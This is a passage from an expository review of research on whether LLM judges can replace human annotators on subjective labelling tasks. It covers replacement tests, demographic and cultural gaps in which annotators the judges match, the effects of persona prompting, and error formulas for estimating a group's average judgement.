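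The sensitivity of the subject therefore doesn't decide whether a judge passes. All the judges passed the test on restaurant reviews, but none passed on persuasiveness or loneliness, even though the human annotators agreed more on loneliness than on any other dataset. High human agreement doesn't guarantee a pass either, because it leaves the judge a smaller margin, which is only 0.01 at an agreement of 0.90.

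No judge passed on hate speech, but the best ones came close. They lowered agreement from 0.53 to 0.50, which is within the margin of about 0.05 at that level of agreement, though the uncertainty was too large for a pass. If the averages held up, a few hundred more items might let them pass. The weakest judge lowered agreement to 0.27, and more items would not change its result. On Scruples too, the small open models did much worse than the leading commercial ones, so a pass for one model is no evidence that a cheaper one would pass.

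On one dataset, made up of images with established correct labels, Omar and colleagues could check whether a judge that passes is more accurate than people. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, eight passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is good evidence that the test works when a correct answer exists. Nobody can run the same check on hate speech without first deciding whose answer is correct. The test also cannot detect errors that the judge shares with the annotators. If every annotator comes from outside a community and misreads its slang, a judge that misreads it in the same way will do well on the test.

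### Larger and smaller groups of annotators

Omar and colleagues tested the effect of differing views by simulating ten annotators in two groups, each with its own correct label for every item. The group sizes ranged from nine and one to five and five. A judge that followed the larger group usually passed, sometimes even when it made slightly more errors than the people it replaced. When one group was much larger, a judge that followed the smaller group rarely passed, even when it made fewer errors by that group's standard than the group's own members. The difference disappeared as the groups approached equal size.

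For example, with nine annotators in one group and one in the other, the judge replaces someone from the larger group nine times out of ten. If its labels match the smaller group's, it often adds a dissenting label to a panel that would otherwise have agreed, which lowers R_m. The simulation isn't specific to machines, so a human annotator from the smaller group would fail the test for the same reason.

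A judge can follow the guidelines and pass the test while reproducing only how the larger group of annotators reads a comment. For example, if the label should capture how disabled people judge a comment but most of the annotators aren't disabled, a pass is mainly evidence that the judge agrees with people who aren't disabled.

One remedy is to run the test separately within each group, drawing every panel from that group's labels. The judge then has to do about as well as a typical member of the group. This takes at least three labels per item from each group, so a project with six groups and 100 comments needs at least 6 × 3 × 100 = 1,800 labels. Testing within groups can change the decision. On DICES-350, four judges passed with the whole pool, but only one passed within all 13 demographic groups.

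The other three failed narrowly, and with so many tests, some failures are likely by chance. A judge with a 95% chance of passing in each of 13 groups would pass in all of them only about half the time if the results were independent. So it is better to name in advance the groups whose judgement matters for the label than to test every group in the file.

The other remedy, an equivalence test, needs no group labels. The judge fails if it either lowers or raises agreement by more than the margin. A judge that is far more consistent than people makes opinion look less divided than it is, so this test suits projects that want to measure that division. But it needs many more items. In simulation, with c raised to 0.125, judges exactly as error-prone as the human annotators passed only 36% of the time with 200 items and 52% with 300. A failure is also hard to interpret, because the judge may have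 failed for being better than the annotators.

An equivalence test gives a small group limited protection because it measures how much a judge agrees with the panel overall, not which annotators it agrees with. A judge that follows the larger group and adds enough random errors could match a typical annotator's overall agreement and still never represent the smaller group's view. If a project knows which groups its annotators belong to, testing within each group is better.

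### When people barely agree

The margin in AltRA-Test grows as people disagree more, which makes the test usable for subjective tasks. But a worthless judge can also pass if the human labels are nearly random. Omar and colleagues simulated a judge that labelled at random. It passed in 62% to 92% of runs when human agreement was below 0.05, in 6% to 12% when agreement was between 0.05 and 0.1, and never when it was between 0.1 and 0.2. They advise against using the test where human agreement is below 0.2.

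This limit rules out some of the most sensitive tasks. Of the three reclaimed slurs that community members judged in Chance and colleagues' study, only the b-word would meet it, and barely. Testing within groups makes the limit harder to meet. In eight of the 13 groups in DICES-350, agreement among members was below 0.2, so passes in those groups are less informative.

Low agreement also causes problems for the Alternative Annotator Test. When the remaining annotators contradict each other, chance largely determines whether the judge or the left-out person matches more of them, and the judge will seldom do clearly better. Calderon and colleagues regard this as useful, because a failure may alert researchers to unclear guidelines or unsuitable annotators. But they warn that a judge may pass against deliberately weak annotators. They ask researchers to report human agreement with every result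 and, when agreement is low, to use more items and a margin below 0.1.

A project with low agreement should find out why its annotators disagree before deciding that their labels are expendable. If people hardly agree beyond chance and their disagreement is noise, replacing them with a cheap judge loses nothing. Omar and colleagues think that a pass at very low agreement can justify the replacement, but that the labels may not be worth having from either source. Disagreement can also be systematic. Suppose two groups of five annotators give opposite labels to every comment, and the members of each group always agree with each other. Alpha is about −0.1 for the pool and 1 within each group, and replacing these ten people with a judge would lose a great deal.

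### Ranking classifiers without matching people

Some projects don't need correct labels for individual comments. A company choosing the best of several hate speech classifiers only needs a judge that ranks them correctly. In *Can LLMs Evaluate What They Cannot Annotate?*, Piot, Otero and colleagues (2025) tested whether judges that disagree with people about individual comments can still rank classifiers correctly.

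The researchers used three small models as judges and gave them no definition of hate speech. On three datasets, one Spanish and two English, Mistral Nemo had a kappa of about 0.3 with the human majority, while Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek stayed below 0.06. The researchers then created artificial classifiers by randomly flipping a growing share of the human majority labels. They scored each classifier once against the human labels and once against the judge's, and compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse. Nemo's tau was about 0.95 or higher on every dataset, and even Llama's was between 0.79 and 0.93.

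A poor judge can still rank classifiers well. Suppose a judge labels 70% of comments correctly, and its errors are independent of the classifiers' errors. A classifier that gets 10% of comments wrong will match the judge on 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66% of them. One that gets 30% wrong will match it on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%. The better classifier still comes first, although both scores are much too low. Llama's results followed this pattern, with scores that differed from the human-based ones by about 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1.

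On Measuring Hate Speech, DeepSeek's tau was −0.75, meaning it tended to rank worse classifiers above better ones, and its labels were no better than chance. A project could discover this only by comparing the judge's labels with human ones, so Piot and colleagues recommend checking the ranking on the dataset in question.

The larger weakness is that real classifiers don't make random errors. Many use language models, as the judge does, and may miss the same things. Suppose 10 comments in a set of 100 contain coded insults that the judge labels harmless, and the judge labels the other 90 correctly. Classifier X misses the same 10 insults and makes no other errors. Classifier Y catches all the insults but gets 8 other comments wrong. By human labels, Y is better, with 92% correct against 90%. By the judge's labels, X scores 100% and Y 82%. The judge is 90% accurate, but its labels still favor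 the wrong classifier, which harms the targets of the coded insults. The random flips in the experiment could not produce this result. But the judges' errors in the study did have a pattern. The majority vote of the three models missed 36% of the hateful posts about Jewish people and 11% of those about women.

Even when a judge ranks two systems in the correct order, its scores don't show that the difference between them is real. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) finds that significance tests on uncorrected judge scores can report far too many false differences, even if the judge agrees closely with people. On rating scales, by most measures of agreement, the risk peaked at levels researchers usually call "almost perfect" and returned to normal only when agreement exceeded 0.99. A small bias in favour of one system's style is enough to cause these errors,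 because with thousands of machine labels, even a tiny difference can look statistically significant.

A team comparing two classifiers can reduce these risks by having people label only the comments on which the classifiers disagree. If both give a comment the same label, they are both right or both wrong, so that comment can't affect which is more accurate. For X and Y, people would need to label only 18 of the 100 comments.

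## Checking whose judgements the judge reproduces

A replacement test compares single labels, even when it is run within one group, but members of a group rarely all give the same label. Researchers can learn more by comparing the distribution of the group's ratings with the distribution of the judge's.

### Measuring the distance between two sets of ratings

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) gives an example where averages are misleading. Four men and four women rated how offensive a Reddit comment was, from 1 (not offensive at all) to 5 (very offensive). The comment, which includes a swear word, attacks old men for making laws about women's bodies. The last row shows how likely one judge, Llama 70B, was to give each rating.

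| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 2.5 |
| Women | 50% | 0% | 25% | 0% | 25% | 2.5 |
| Judge | 0% | 7% | 40% | 52% | 1% | 3.47 |

Men and women gave the same mean rating, so comparing means puts the judge 0.97 points too high for both groups. But the men all chose 2 or 3, while the women's ratings ranged from one end of the scale to the other.

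The earth mover's distance captures this difference. It treats each set of ratings as a pile of earth spread over five spots, and measures how much earth has to move, and how far, to turn one pile into the other. On a five-point scale, this means comparing the share of ratings at or below each of the first four points:

EMD = |P₁ − Q₁| + |P₂ − Q₂| + |P₃ − Q₃| + |P₄ − Q₄|

P₂, for example, is the share of the judge's ratings that are 2 or lower, and Q₂ is the same share for the group. For the Reddit comment:

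Men: |0 − 0| + |0.07 − 0.50| + |0.47 − 1| + |0.99 − 1| = 0.97

Women: |0 − 0.50| + |0.07 − 0.50| + |0.47 − 0.75| + |0.99 − 0.75| = 1.45

The judge's ratings would have to move 0.97 steps on average to match the men's and 1.45 steps to match the women's. Occhipinti and colleagues divide the distance by 4, the largest possible value, and subtract the result from 1. This gives a similarity score of 0.76 for the men and 0.64 for the women, where 1 is a perfect match. (Eight people can't show how men and women in general see the comment, so the example only illustrates the calculation.)

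The judge's row comes from the probabilities that the model assigns to the five possible answers. If a company doesn't reveal these probabilities, a researcher can ask the model the same question many times and count the answers.

The measure can make a judge seem to match a group less well when fewer of the group's members rate each item. Suppose groups A and B are both evenly split between ratings of 2 and 3, and a judge predicts exactly that split. If only one member of group B rates the item, the rating is either 2 or 3, and the judge's prediction is 0.5 steps away from it either way. If four members of group A rate it, the average distance is only 0.19 steps. The judge then seems to match group A better by about 0.08 on the similarity score, although it is equally right about both groups. Researchers can avoid this by drawing the same number of labels from each group for each item.

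### Whom judges match by default

Occhipinti and colleagues tested 23 open-weight (downloadable) models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Twelve were instruction-tuned, meaning developers had trained them further to follow requests. The other 11 were base models, which have only learned to continue text. The models rated the offensiveness of Reddit comments, the politeness of workplace emails and the intimacy of Twitter posts. The researchers compared the models' ratings with 43,402 ratings from 971 human annotators.

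When the prompt didn't mention any group, the models matched White and college-educated annotators best. The instruction-tuned models' average similarity score was 0.047 higher for White annotators than for Black annotators, or about 0.19 steps on the five-point scale. The scores for men and women differed by less than 0.01. When the researchers kept only one random label per group for each item, the racial gap shrank but remained in every instruction-tuned model, while most of the base models' gap disappeared. The size of these gaps is therefore less reliable than their direction.

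The models' default tendency to match White and college-educated annotators is also weaker on offensiveness, the most human-sensitive of the three tasks. The average gap between their match with White annotators and their match with Black annotators was 0.023, and three of the 12 instruction-tuned models didn't match White annotators better than Black annotators. Nine of the 12 came closest to annotators with a high-school education or less. The match with college-educated annotators therefore comes mainly from the politeness task, and a project that labels offensive comments shouldn't assume that its judge will show the same pattern.

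Commercial models show a similar racial gap. In *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024) measured how far GPT-4o's and Claude's ratings were from those of individual annotators. The models were 0.19 to 0.22 points further from Black annotators than from White ones on offensiveness, and 0.14 to 0.15 points further on politeness. Gender had no significant effect. But on offensiveness the distance grew by about 0.01 points with each year of the annotator's age, so a 40-year age difference may matter more than race. Both studies used offensiveness and politeness ratings from the same dataset, POPQUORN, so they are good evidence that different models behave alike, but weaker evidence that the gap would appear with other annotators.

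### The evidence against a demographic bias

Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, came to the opposite conclusion. They had GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash label texts from four datasets, using three prompts for each. The datasets were POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings, its politeness ratings, and two sets of toxicity labels, one for social media posts (NLPositionality) and one for comments by Wikipedia editors. For each human label, they recorded whether the model's label matched it exactly, then tested whether the annotator's gender, race or education predicted a match.

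These traits predicted very little about which annotators the models agreed with. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference between two groups, the results ranged from 0.46 to 0.55. The direction of the preference also changed with the dataset. The models agreed more with white annotators on offensiveness and politeness, but more with non-white annotators on NLPositionality. They agreed more with men on the Wikipedia comments, but less on NLPositionality. Within each dataset, the three models mostly leaned the same way, which suggests the annotators or the task produced the pattern. Brown and colleagues conclude that researchers can use LLMs to label social science data "without substantial representational harms".

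Disagreement among the annotators was by far the best predictor. The more they disagreed about a text, the less often a model matched any one of them. This is partly arithmetic, as the researchers acknowledge. If ten people all label a comment toxic, a model can match all ten, but if they split evenly, it can match at most five. The result shows that most mismatches occur on texts that also divide people, but it doesn't rule out a smaller tendency for models to side with one group on those texts.

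The choice of models seems unlikely to explain why this study disagrees with the other two. *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (Alipour, Sen and colleagues, 2024) used two of the same models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and did find a consistent racial gap. Across five datasets with about 220,000 labels, the models' ratings correlated less well with Black annotators' average ratings than with White annotators'. No other demographic difference was consistent across the datasets.

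The choice of tasks explains part of the conflict. Brown and colleagues also found more agreement with White annotators on the POPQUORN data, which they share with the studies that found a gap. Their case that the gap is inconsistent rests largely on NLPositionality. On that dataset, Alipour and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini had a correlation of 0.66 with White annotators, 0.65 with Asian annotators and 0.41 with Black annotators. Brown and colleagues had combined all non-White annotators into one group, which can hide a poor match with Black annotators behind a good match with Asian ones.

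The measures also differ. Exact agreement ignores how far apart two labels are, so it can hide a gap between groups. Suppose a judge rates a comment 3, group A splits evenly between 3 and 4, and group B splits evenly between 3 and 1. The judge agrees exactly with half of each group, but its earth mover's distance is 0.5 for group A and 1 for group B. The correlations may instead exaggerate the gap, because Black annotators supplied few of the labels in most of the datasets, and an average of few labels is noisy.

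Alipour and colleagues' analysis of individual labels avoids that problem. Demographic traits and the choice of dataset explained little of whether a model matched an annotator (a pseudo-R² of 0.015, where 0 means no explanatory power). Adding the difficulty of the text, the annotator's sensitivity, agreement within the annotator's group and the label itself raised the figure to 0.213. But the gap between White and Black annotators grew slightly with these additions, enough to lower a 60% chance of a match to about 57%.

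The studies therefore agree more than their conclusions suggest. Demographic gaps are small compared with ordinary disagreement, and most of them change direction from one dataset to another. The lower match with Black annotators is the exception. That gap of three percentage points may not matter to a political scientist estimating how civil a debate was, but it matters more to researchers studying how Black users judge offensive posts.

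### What persona prompting changes

If a judge's default ratings match some groups less well than others, an obvious remedy is persona prompting, which means telling the model to answer as a member of a named group. Occhipinti and colleagues added a line to the prompt stating one or two of the annotator's attributes (race, age, gender or education) and checked whether the judge's ratings moved closer to that group's.

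For instruction-tuned models, personas had an average effect close to zero because gains for some groups cancelled losses for others. Personas improved the match with White annotators and with men, but worsened it with women, Asian annotators and especially Black annotators. The losses were largest on offensiveness. Telling a model to answer as a Black person lowered its similarity to Black annotators by 0.074, and telling it to answer as a Black woman lowered its similarity to Black women by 0.087. The loss for Black women is equivalent to moving about a third of the judge's ratings one step further from theirs. When the researchers resampled both annotators and models, this loss stayed between 0.051 and 0.132 in 95% of repetitions, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A differently worded persona made the losses larger.

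To find out why, Occhipinti and colleagues measured how far each group's actual average rating was from the overall average, and compared that with how far the persona moved the judge's average. The table shows their results for instruction-tuned models on offensiveness, converted to points on the five-point scale.

| Persona | The group's real difference from all annotators | Change that the persona caused |
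|---|---|---|
| White | −0.07 | −0.10 |
| Black | +0.21 | +0.32 |
| Asian | −0.01 | +0.04 |
| Man | +0.02 | −0.02 |
| Woman | +0.01 | +0.16 |
| Black woman | +0.24 | +0.42 |

The columns don't match, so the personas did not reproduce each group's judgements. The Black persona exaggerated a real difference by about half, and the woman persona produced a difference that barely existed among annotators. On politeness, Asian annotators gave slightly lower ratings than others, but the Asian persona raised the judge's ratings. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that a persona triggers the model's stereotype of a group.

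Part of the effect has a simpler explanation, which the researchers also describe. Personas mostly raised ratings, whichever group they named. On offensiveness, the more a persona raised a judge's ratings, the worse the match became (r = −0.93). On politeness, where the judges had started about 0.8 points too low, the increase improved the match, even though only five of 11 personas moved the ratings in the direction of the group's real difference. But the White and man personas slightly lowered offensiveness ratings, while the Black and woman personas raised them. That pattern fits a stereotype about who takes offence, and a general increase can't explain it.

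Personas improved the base models' match with every group, so the researchers suspect that instruction tuning causes these losses. However, the base models started with a worse match and had more room to improve. Larger models matched people better in general but responded to personas no more accurately than smaller ones.

These results cover three English-language tasks and models of up to 70 billion parameters, which answered without reasoning first. Larger reasoning models may respond differently, so anyone who plans to use personas with one should test it first.

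Such a test needs a control, because almost any extra detail in a prompt can change a rating. Schäfer and colleagues compared demographic personas with placebo personas that gave a height, a zodiac sign and a house number. The placebos sometimes changed individual ratings more than the demographic details did, although not in any consistent pattern. So when ratings change under a demographic persona, researchers can't assume that the model is using what it has learned about the group.

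### Misportrayal and flattening

Longer answers make the weaknesses of personas easier to see. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, studied 16 identities, defined by race, gender, age or disability, with 3,200 human participants. Some participants answered questions as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. The researchers then checked which of these two sets of answers four models' responses resembled when the models answered as members of those groups.

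Wang and colleagues call it misportrayal when a model's answers resemble outsiders' imitations of a group more than the group's own answers. It was common when models answered as non-binary people or people with impaired vision. Asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, for example, GPT-4 mentioned being unable to see images of crowds at the border. Wang and colleagues suggest that training data causes this. Text seldom identifies its author's group, so a model that learns from the words "blind person" may well be learning what sighted people write about blind people.

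The second problem is flattening, in which a model's answers for a group vary less than the group's own. Training rewards a model for producing likely text, so less common views within a group tend to disappear. Raising the model's temperature, which makes its output more random, reduced flattening but didn't eliminate it.

This study provides only limited evidence about judges. Its models date from 2023, and it found no misportrayal on more constrained tasks such as rating toxicity, because the personas changed the answers too little. The later results on offensiveness show that personas can distort ratings, at least in other models.

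Flattening can be hard to spot in ratings because a similarity score may improve while it happens. When Llama 70B rated the comment about laws on women's bodies as a woman, it assigned a probability of 0.84 to "not offensive at all" and 0.00 to "very offensive". Its similarity to the four women rose from 0.64 to 0.67, although one of them had found the comment very offensive. An evaluator should therefore also compare the spread of the judge's ratings with that of the group's.

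### Differences that depend on the content

A judge can also be too lenient or too strict about content that concerns a particular group, whichever group the annotators belong to. *StereoTales* measured this by having 247 people in the United Kingdom and 23 models rate 1,580 associations that the same models had produced in short stories, such as a link between being Jewish and working in finance. Raters scored from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that each association reinforced a harmful stereotype.

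The models' average was only about 0.11 points lower than people's, but the difference depended on the subject.

| Models' harm ratings compared with people's | Subject of the stereotype |
|---|---|
| Lower, by 0.13 to 0.31 points | Age, marital status, political orientation, education, living in a city or the country, employment, income, religion, immigration status |
| Higher, by 0.12 points | Gender |

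The researchers point out that work on fairness and safety has long focused on gender, so developers may have trained models to be especially careful about it. Whatever the cause, a company that validated its judge only on sexist content would not discover that the judge underrates the harm of stereotypes about immigrants or poor people.

These differences are small, but the study measured them against only one panel. About 90% of the raters were White, and all lived in one country. The researchers chose a uniform panel to get a consistent standard, but a stereotype that is harmful mainly in India or Brazil may mean little to raters in Britain. The study therefore can't show how far the models' judgements are from those of the people each stereotype targets.

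### Judges across cultures

The choice of panel matters even more for social norms, since people within each of two countries can largely agree on an answer while the two countries disagree with each other. In *Jury Duty*, Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) generated 626 images of American and Chinese food, clothing and buildings, and wrote questions about them that invite a value judgement. For instance, many Americans associate convenience store food with low quality, while many people in China associate it with a fresh, reliable meal. Five American and five Chinese annotators, all familiar with both cultures, rated each image on a five-point scale.

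Agreement was high within each country, with an alpha of 0.86 among the Americans and 0.74 among the Chinese. The two countries' average ratings were almost unrelated (r = −0.12) and differed by 1.77 points on average. The researchers deliberately included items likely to divide the countries, so this isn't an estimate of how much Americans and Chinese people disagree in general. But it shows that a judge could match the pooled average and still be far from both groups.

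The six judges, three American and three Chinese, were on average closer to the Chinese annotators (1.03 points away) than to the Americans (1.37). Nearly all of this difference came from images of Chinese subjects, where the judges were 0.94 points from the Chinese annotators and 1.83 from the Americans. Much of the pattern arises because the judges rarely gave low ratings (only 6% to 16% were 1 or 2), and the Chinese annotators often gave higher ratings than the Americans on the items that divided the countries. A judge that is merely lenient will therefore seem to share the views of whichever group is more lenient.

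Leniency doesn't fully explain why the judges agreed more with the Chinese annotators. When Lee and colleagues told the six judges to answer as Americans, five still rated Chinese images more like the Chinese annotators did. Showing the judges examples of real ratings didn't correct this either. The nationality of the company behind a model made only a small difference.

Other studies find that a judge's agreement with annotators in one community is weak evidence that it will agree with those in another. For *Toward Cultural Alignment* (Ochieng, Ali and colleagues, 2026), 19 members of five African communities scored AI-generated illustrated stories about living with diabetes from 0 to 100 for how well they fitted the community's life. Five automated judges scored the same stories with the same scoring guide. Their scores correlated strongly with those of Luo annotators in Kenya (0.82 to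 0.89), but no judge's scores correlated significantly with those of AmaXhosa annotators in South Africa. For the Xichangana community in Mozambique, the judges' scores were 35 to 45 points too high. A project that had checked its judge only with Luo annotators would have missed both failures. However, there were only about four annotators per community, and language may explain some of the difference, since the Mozambican stories were in Portuguese and the others were in English.

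A judge can match people in one country poorly without being culturally biased. In *CuBEs* (Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji, 2026), five people in each of 12 countries decided whether chatbots in short scenes showed behaviour such as stereotyping or political bias. Only one of the 11 questions the scenes were based on received the same majority answer in every country, though some of the differences may have arisen because the scenes were adapted to each country's culture. The four automated judges agreed best with people in the countries where people agreed best with one another. As in Brown and colleagues' study, some of the apparent mismatch between a judge and a group comes from disagreement within the group.

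### The check and the data it needs

These findings suggest the following check for a project that wants to use a judge on a human-sensitive task.

1. Before collecting labels, name the groups whose judgement the label should reflect. Keep groups separate if their views may differ, so that "non-white" or "non-Western" doesn't hide the difference.
2. Have members of every group rate the same items, ask for their own judgement, and record who gave each rating.
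3. Run the judge with the exact prompt the project will use, and record its whole distribution of ratings for each item.
4. Calculate the earth mover's distance between the judge and each group, using the same number of labels per group for each item, and average it over the items. Report each group separately.
5. Compare each group's average rating and spread with the judge's. A judge that is too high by the same amount for every group has a general error, which the project may be able to correct. If the amount differs between groups, a single correction would help some and hurt others.
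6. Repeat the comparison for each kind of content, such as posts about religion and posts about gender.

The distance is meaningful only when compared with human distances. For each group, the researcher can calculate how far one member's ratings are from those of the other members, and how far an outsider's are. The judge should give a single rating for this comparison, as each person does. Suppose the project would otherwise hire outsiders. If their ratings are 0.9 steps from the group's and the judge's are 0.7 steps away, the judge represents the group better than the outsiders would. If another member's ratings are 0.5 steps away, recruiting from the group would be better still.

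Five ratings from each of two groups on 200 items make 2,000 labels. Suppose the difference between the judge's distances to the two groups varies from item to item with a standard deviation of 0.7 steps. The standard error of the average difference is then

0.7 / √200 = 0.05

The project would clearly detect a gap of 0.19 steps, the overall difference between White and Black annotators in Occhipinti and colleagues' study. It could miss the 0.09-step gap they found on offensiveness, which is less than two standard errors. The calculation assumes many different annotators, so resampling annotators as well as items gives a more realistic margin of error.

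A persona changes the prompt, so the project has to repeat the check for each persona it plans to use. It should add a placebo persona as a control and compare the change in the judge's average rating with the actual difference between the group's ratings and everyone else's. This comparison needs ratings from the group itself, so a project that uses persona prompts still has to recruit members of the group.

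## Using a model to predict a group's average judgement

Comparing a judge with a whole group takes many ratings from that group, and most projects can afford only a few per comment. The best argument for replacing annotators starts from this shortage. *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) considers a project that wants a group's average judgement, such as the share of women who find a comment toxic. Nobody can observe that share directly. A few women's labels, a man's guess and a model's guess are all estimates of it, so the project should use whichever has the smallest error.

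On this argument, the right label does depend on how the people concerned would judge, but asking a handful of them is not always the best way to find out.

Perspective-taking means estimating how a group would judge an item instead of giving one's own judgement. A direct annotator answers "Do you find this comment toxic?", while a perspective-taker, human or machine, answers "What percentage of women would find this comment toxic?" The model does not play a member of the group, as it would in persona prompting.

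### The error of an estimate

Let f be the true share of the group that finds a comment toxic. Each estimate differs from f by a bias, μ (mu), plus a random part, r, that averages to zero. The bias is the average error of all estimates from that kind of source, such as one model or male annotators. The average of k estimates is then

f + μ + (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₖ) / k

The mean squared error is the expected square of the difference between this average and f. Because the random parts average to zero, it equals μ² plus the variance of their average. If each random part has variance V, and any two have a correlation of γ (gamma), that variance is

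[kV + k(k − 1)γV] / k² = γV + (1 − γ)V / k

which gives the formula that Amin and colleagues use:

mean squared error = μ² + γV + (1 − γ)V / k

The squared bias, μ², stays the same however many estimates a project collects. If safety training makes a model rate toxicity 10 points too high, asking it again will not reduce that error.

The correlation floor, γV, comes from random errors that estimators share. If a news story has made this week's annotators more sensitive to a word, their estimates all rise, and averaging them doesn't remove the shift. With V = 0.04 and γ = 0.25, one unbiased estimate has an error of 0.04, and the average of ten has an error of 0.01 + 0.003 = 0.013. Averaging more estimates cannot bring the error below 0.01.

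Only the remaining variance, (1 − γ)V / k, shrinks as k grows.

Direct labels from randomly chosen members of the group have no bias, because the average of such labels is the target by definition. If the members answer independently, there is no correlation floor either. But one yes or no is a crude estimate of a percentage. If 30% of the group find a comment toxic, a "yes" counts as 100% and misses by 0.7, while a "no" counts as 0% and misses by 0.3. The expected squared error of one label is

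0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21

and the average of k labels has an error of 0.21 / k. Now take a model that always answers 45%. It is wrong by 0.15 and has almost no variance, so its error is 0.15² = 0.0225.

| Direct labels | Error of their average | Error of the model | More accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.210 | 0.0225 | Model |
| 3 | 0.070 | 0.0225 | Model |
| 5 | 0.042 | 0.0225 | Model |
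| 9 | 0.023 | 0.0225 | Model, barely |
| 10 | 0.021 | 0.0225 | People |
| 20 | 0.011 | 0.0225 | People |

In an illustrative case, human labels become more accurate than the model's estimate once there are ten of them. In Amin and colleagues' experiment, one model estimate of women's judgement was about as accurate as three to five direct labels.

That is useful to a project that can afford only three labels, but it isn't very precise. If 30% of women find a comment toxic, an estimate based on three to five labels is typically off by 20 to 26 percentage points.

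The number of labels needed to match the model also depends on how divided the group is. If 98% of the group find a comment toxic, one person's label has an expected squared error of 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0196, which is lower than the 0.15² = 0.0225 of a model that is wrong by 0.15. The model helps most on comments that divide the group, which are also the ones where people most often ask whose judgement a label represents.

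### Tests on toxicity and social norms

The toxicity experiment builds on Duan, Li and colleagues (2025), who studied human perspective-taking in *Exploring the Cost-Effectiveness of Perspective Taking in Crowdsourcing Subjective Assessment*. They chose 120 online comments, half aimed at women and half at men, with equal numbers from the least, middle and most toxic thirds of a larger collection. About 54 women and 54 men gave their own ratings of each comment, and the share of each group who chose "toxic" or "very toxic" served as the true value. Other participants then estimated these shares without seeing the ratings.

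When all annotators cost the same, direct labels were always better. Perspective-takers' estimates varied less but were more biased. They were better only when direct labels were much more expensive and the budget was small. For example, if a woman's label cost ten times as much as a man's, up to ten men's estimates of women's judgement were more accurate than the single woman's label that the same money would buy.

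Amin and colleagues added ratings and estimates from non-binary people, then asked models for the same percentages. For women, men and non-binary people, a single estimate from any of three GPT models had a lower error than a single human perspective-taker or a single direct annotator. The human perspective-takers tended to underestimate how many people would find a comment toxic, while some models overestimated it. Amin and colleagues also tested models from the Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek families, and the differences between models were large enough that some did better than a human perspective-taker and others did worse.

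Amin and colleagues explain people's larger bias by dividing it into two errors. A man who estimates how women judge a remark about harassment may think mostly of the women he knows, who may be less sensitive to it than women in general. His own tolerance for such remarks may also influence his estimate. If each error lowers the estimate by 10 points, it is 20 points too low, and the squared error is 0.04, twice the sum of the two errors squared separately (0.01 + 0.01). A model's information about women comes mostly from its original training text, and its caution about toxicity from later training. Its two errors are therefore less likely to be in the same direction and may even cancel.

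The evidence for this explanation is indirect, because nobody measured the two kinds of mistake separately. Outsiders did make larger errors than members of the group, especially when women estimated men's judgements, and the model's error varied little between groups.

Models also predict social norms well. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) used 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. Each of 555 Americans rated 50 of them from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). GPT-4.5's estimates of the average ratings were closer to the real averages than any participant's own ratings were. When three later models had to answer in whole numbers, as the participants did, each was still more accurate than 96% to 99% of participants.

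However, the participants gave their own ratings, while the models predicted an average. The error formula explains much of the result, because one person's rating includes ordinary variation in opinion and a prediction of the average doesn't. Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that when people rate how appropriate something is, they are reporting a shared norm as they perceive it. That is plausible for belching in church, but less so for a joke about disability, where the aim is to learn how disabled annotators themselves react.

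### Asking again, or asking other models

Amin and colleagues found only modest gains from averaging a model's repeated answers, and making the output more random barely helped. Repeated answers from one model vary so little that averaging them removes hardly any error. For example, if a model answers 44%, 45% and 46% on three runs and the true share is 30%, the average is still 15 points too high.

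Collecting more answers from a model can also create false confidence. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) gives the example of a survey question to which 40% of people would answer yes, but 60% of simulated respondents do. With a few simulated answers, the confidence interval is wide and includes 40%. By about 18 answers, it has narrowed around 60% and no longer includes 40%. The paper proposes testing the model on similar questions that people have already answered, to find the largest number of simulated answers for which the intervals still usually contain the human result. Under certain assumptions, the model's answers are as informative as answers from that many people.

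A project that needs the percentage of annotators who would choose a label should ask the model for it directly. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, compared this with asking a model for the most likely label ten times and counting its answers. On items that divided annotators, asking directly gave a more accurate percentage in 98% of 120 comparisons.

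Averaging different models could cancel out some of their errors if those errors were independent. In Amin and colleagues' tests, averaging large models from different families reduced the error a little, but the average was often worse than the best single model. This is because models tend to err in the same direction, as Strimling and colleagues' data show. All four models rated mumbling at the movies as less acceptable than people did, by 2.73, 2.08, 2.75 and 2.96 points, so averaging them leaves an error of 2.63 points. Across all the scenarios, the correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60.

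Work on other tasks points the same way. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another, and found that together they carried only about 2.2 independent votes' worth of information. In the error formula, k unbiased estimates with correlation γ are worth k / (1 + (k − 1)γ) independent ones, so a correlation of 0.39 would produce that figure:

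9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2

Training the same model a second time from a different random starting point helps even less, adding only 0.11 of an independent judge in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026). Better models may not solve the problem either, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that more accurate models share more of their errors.

### Groups that models predict less well

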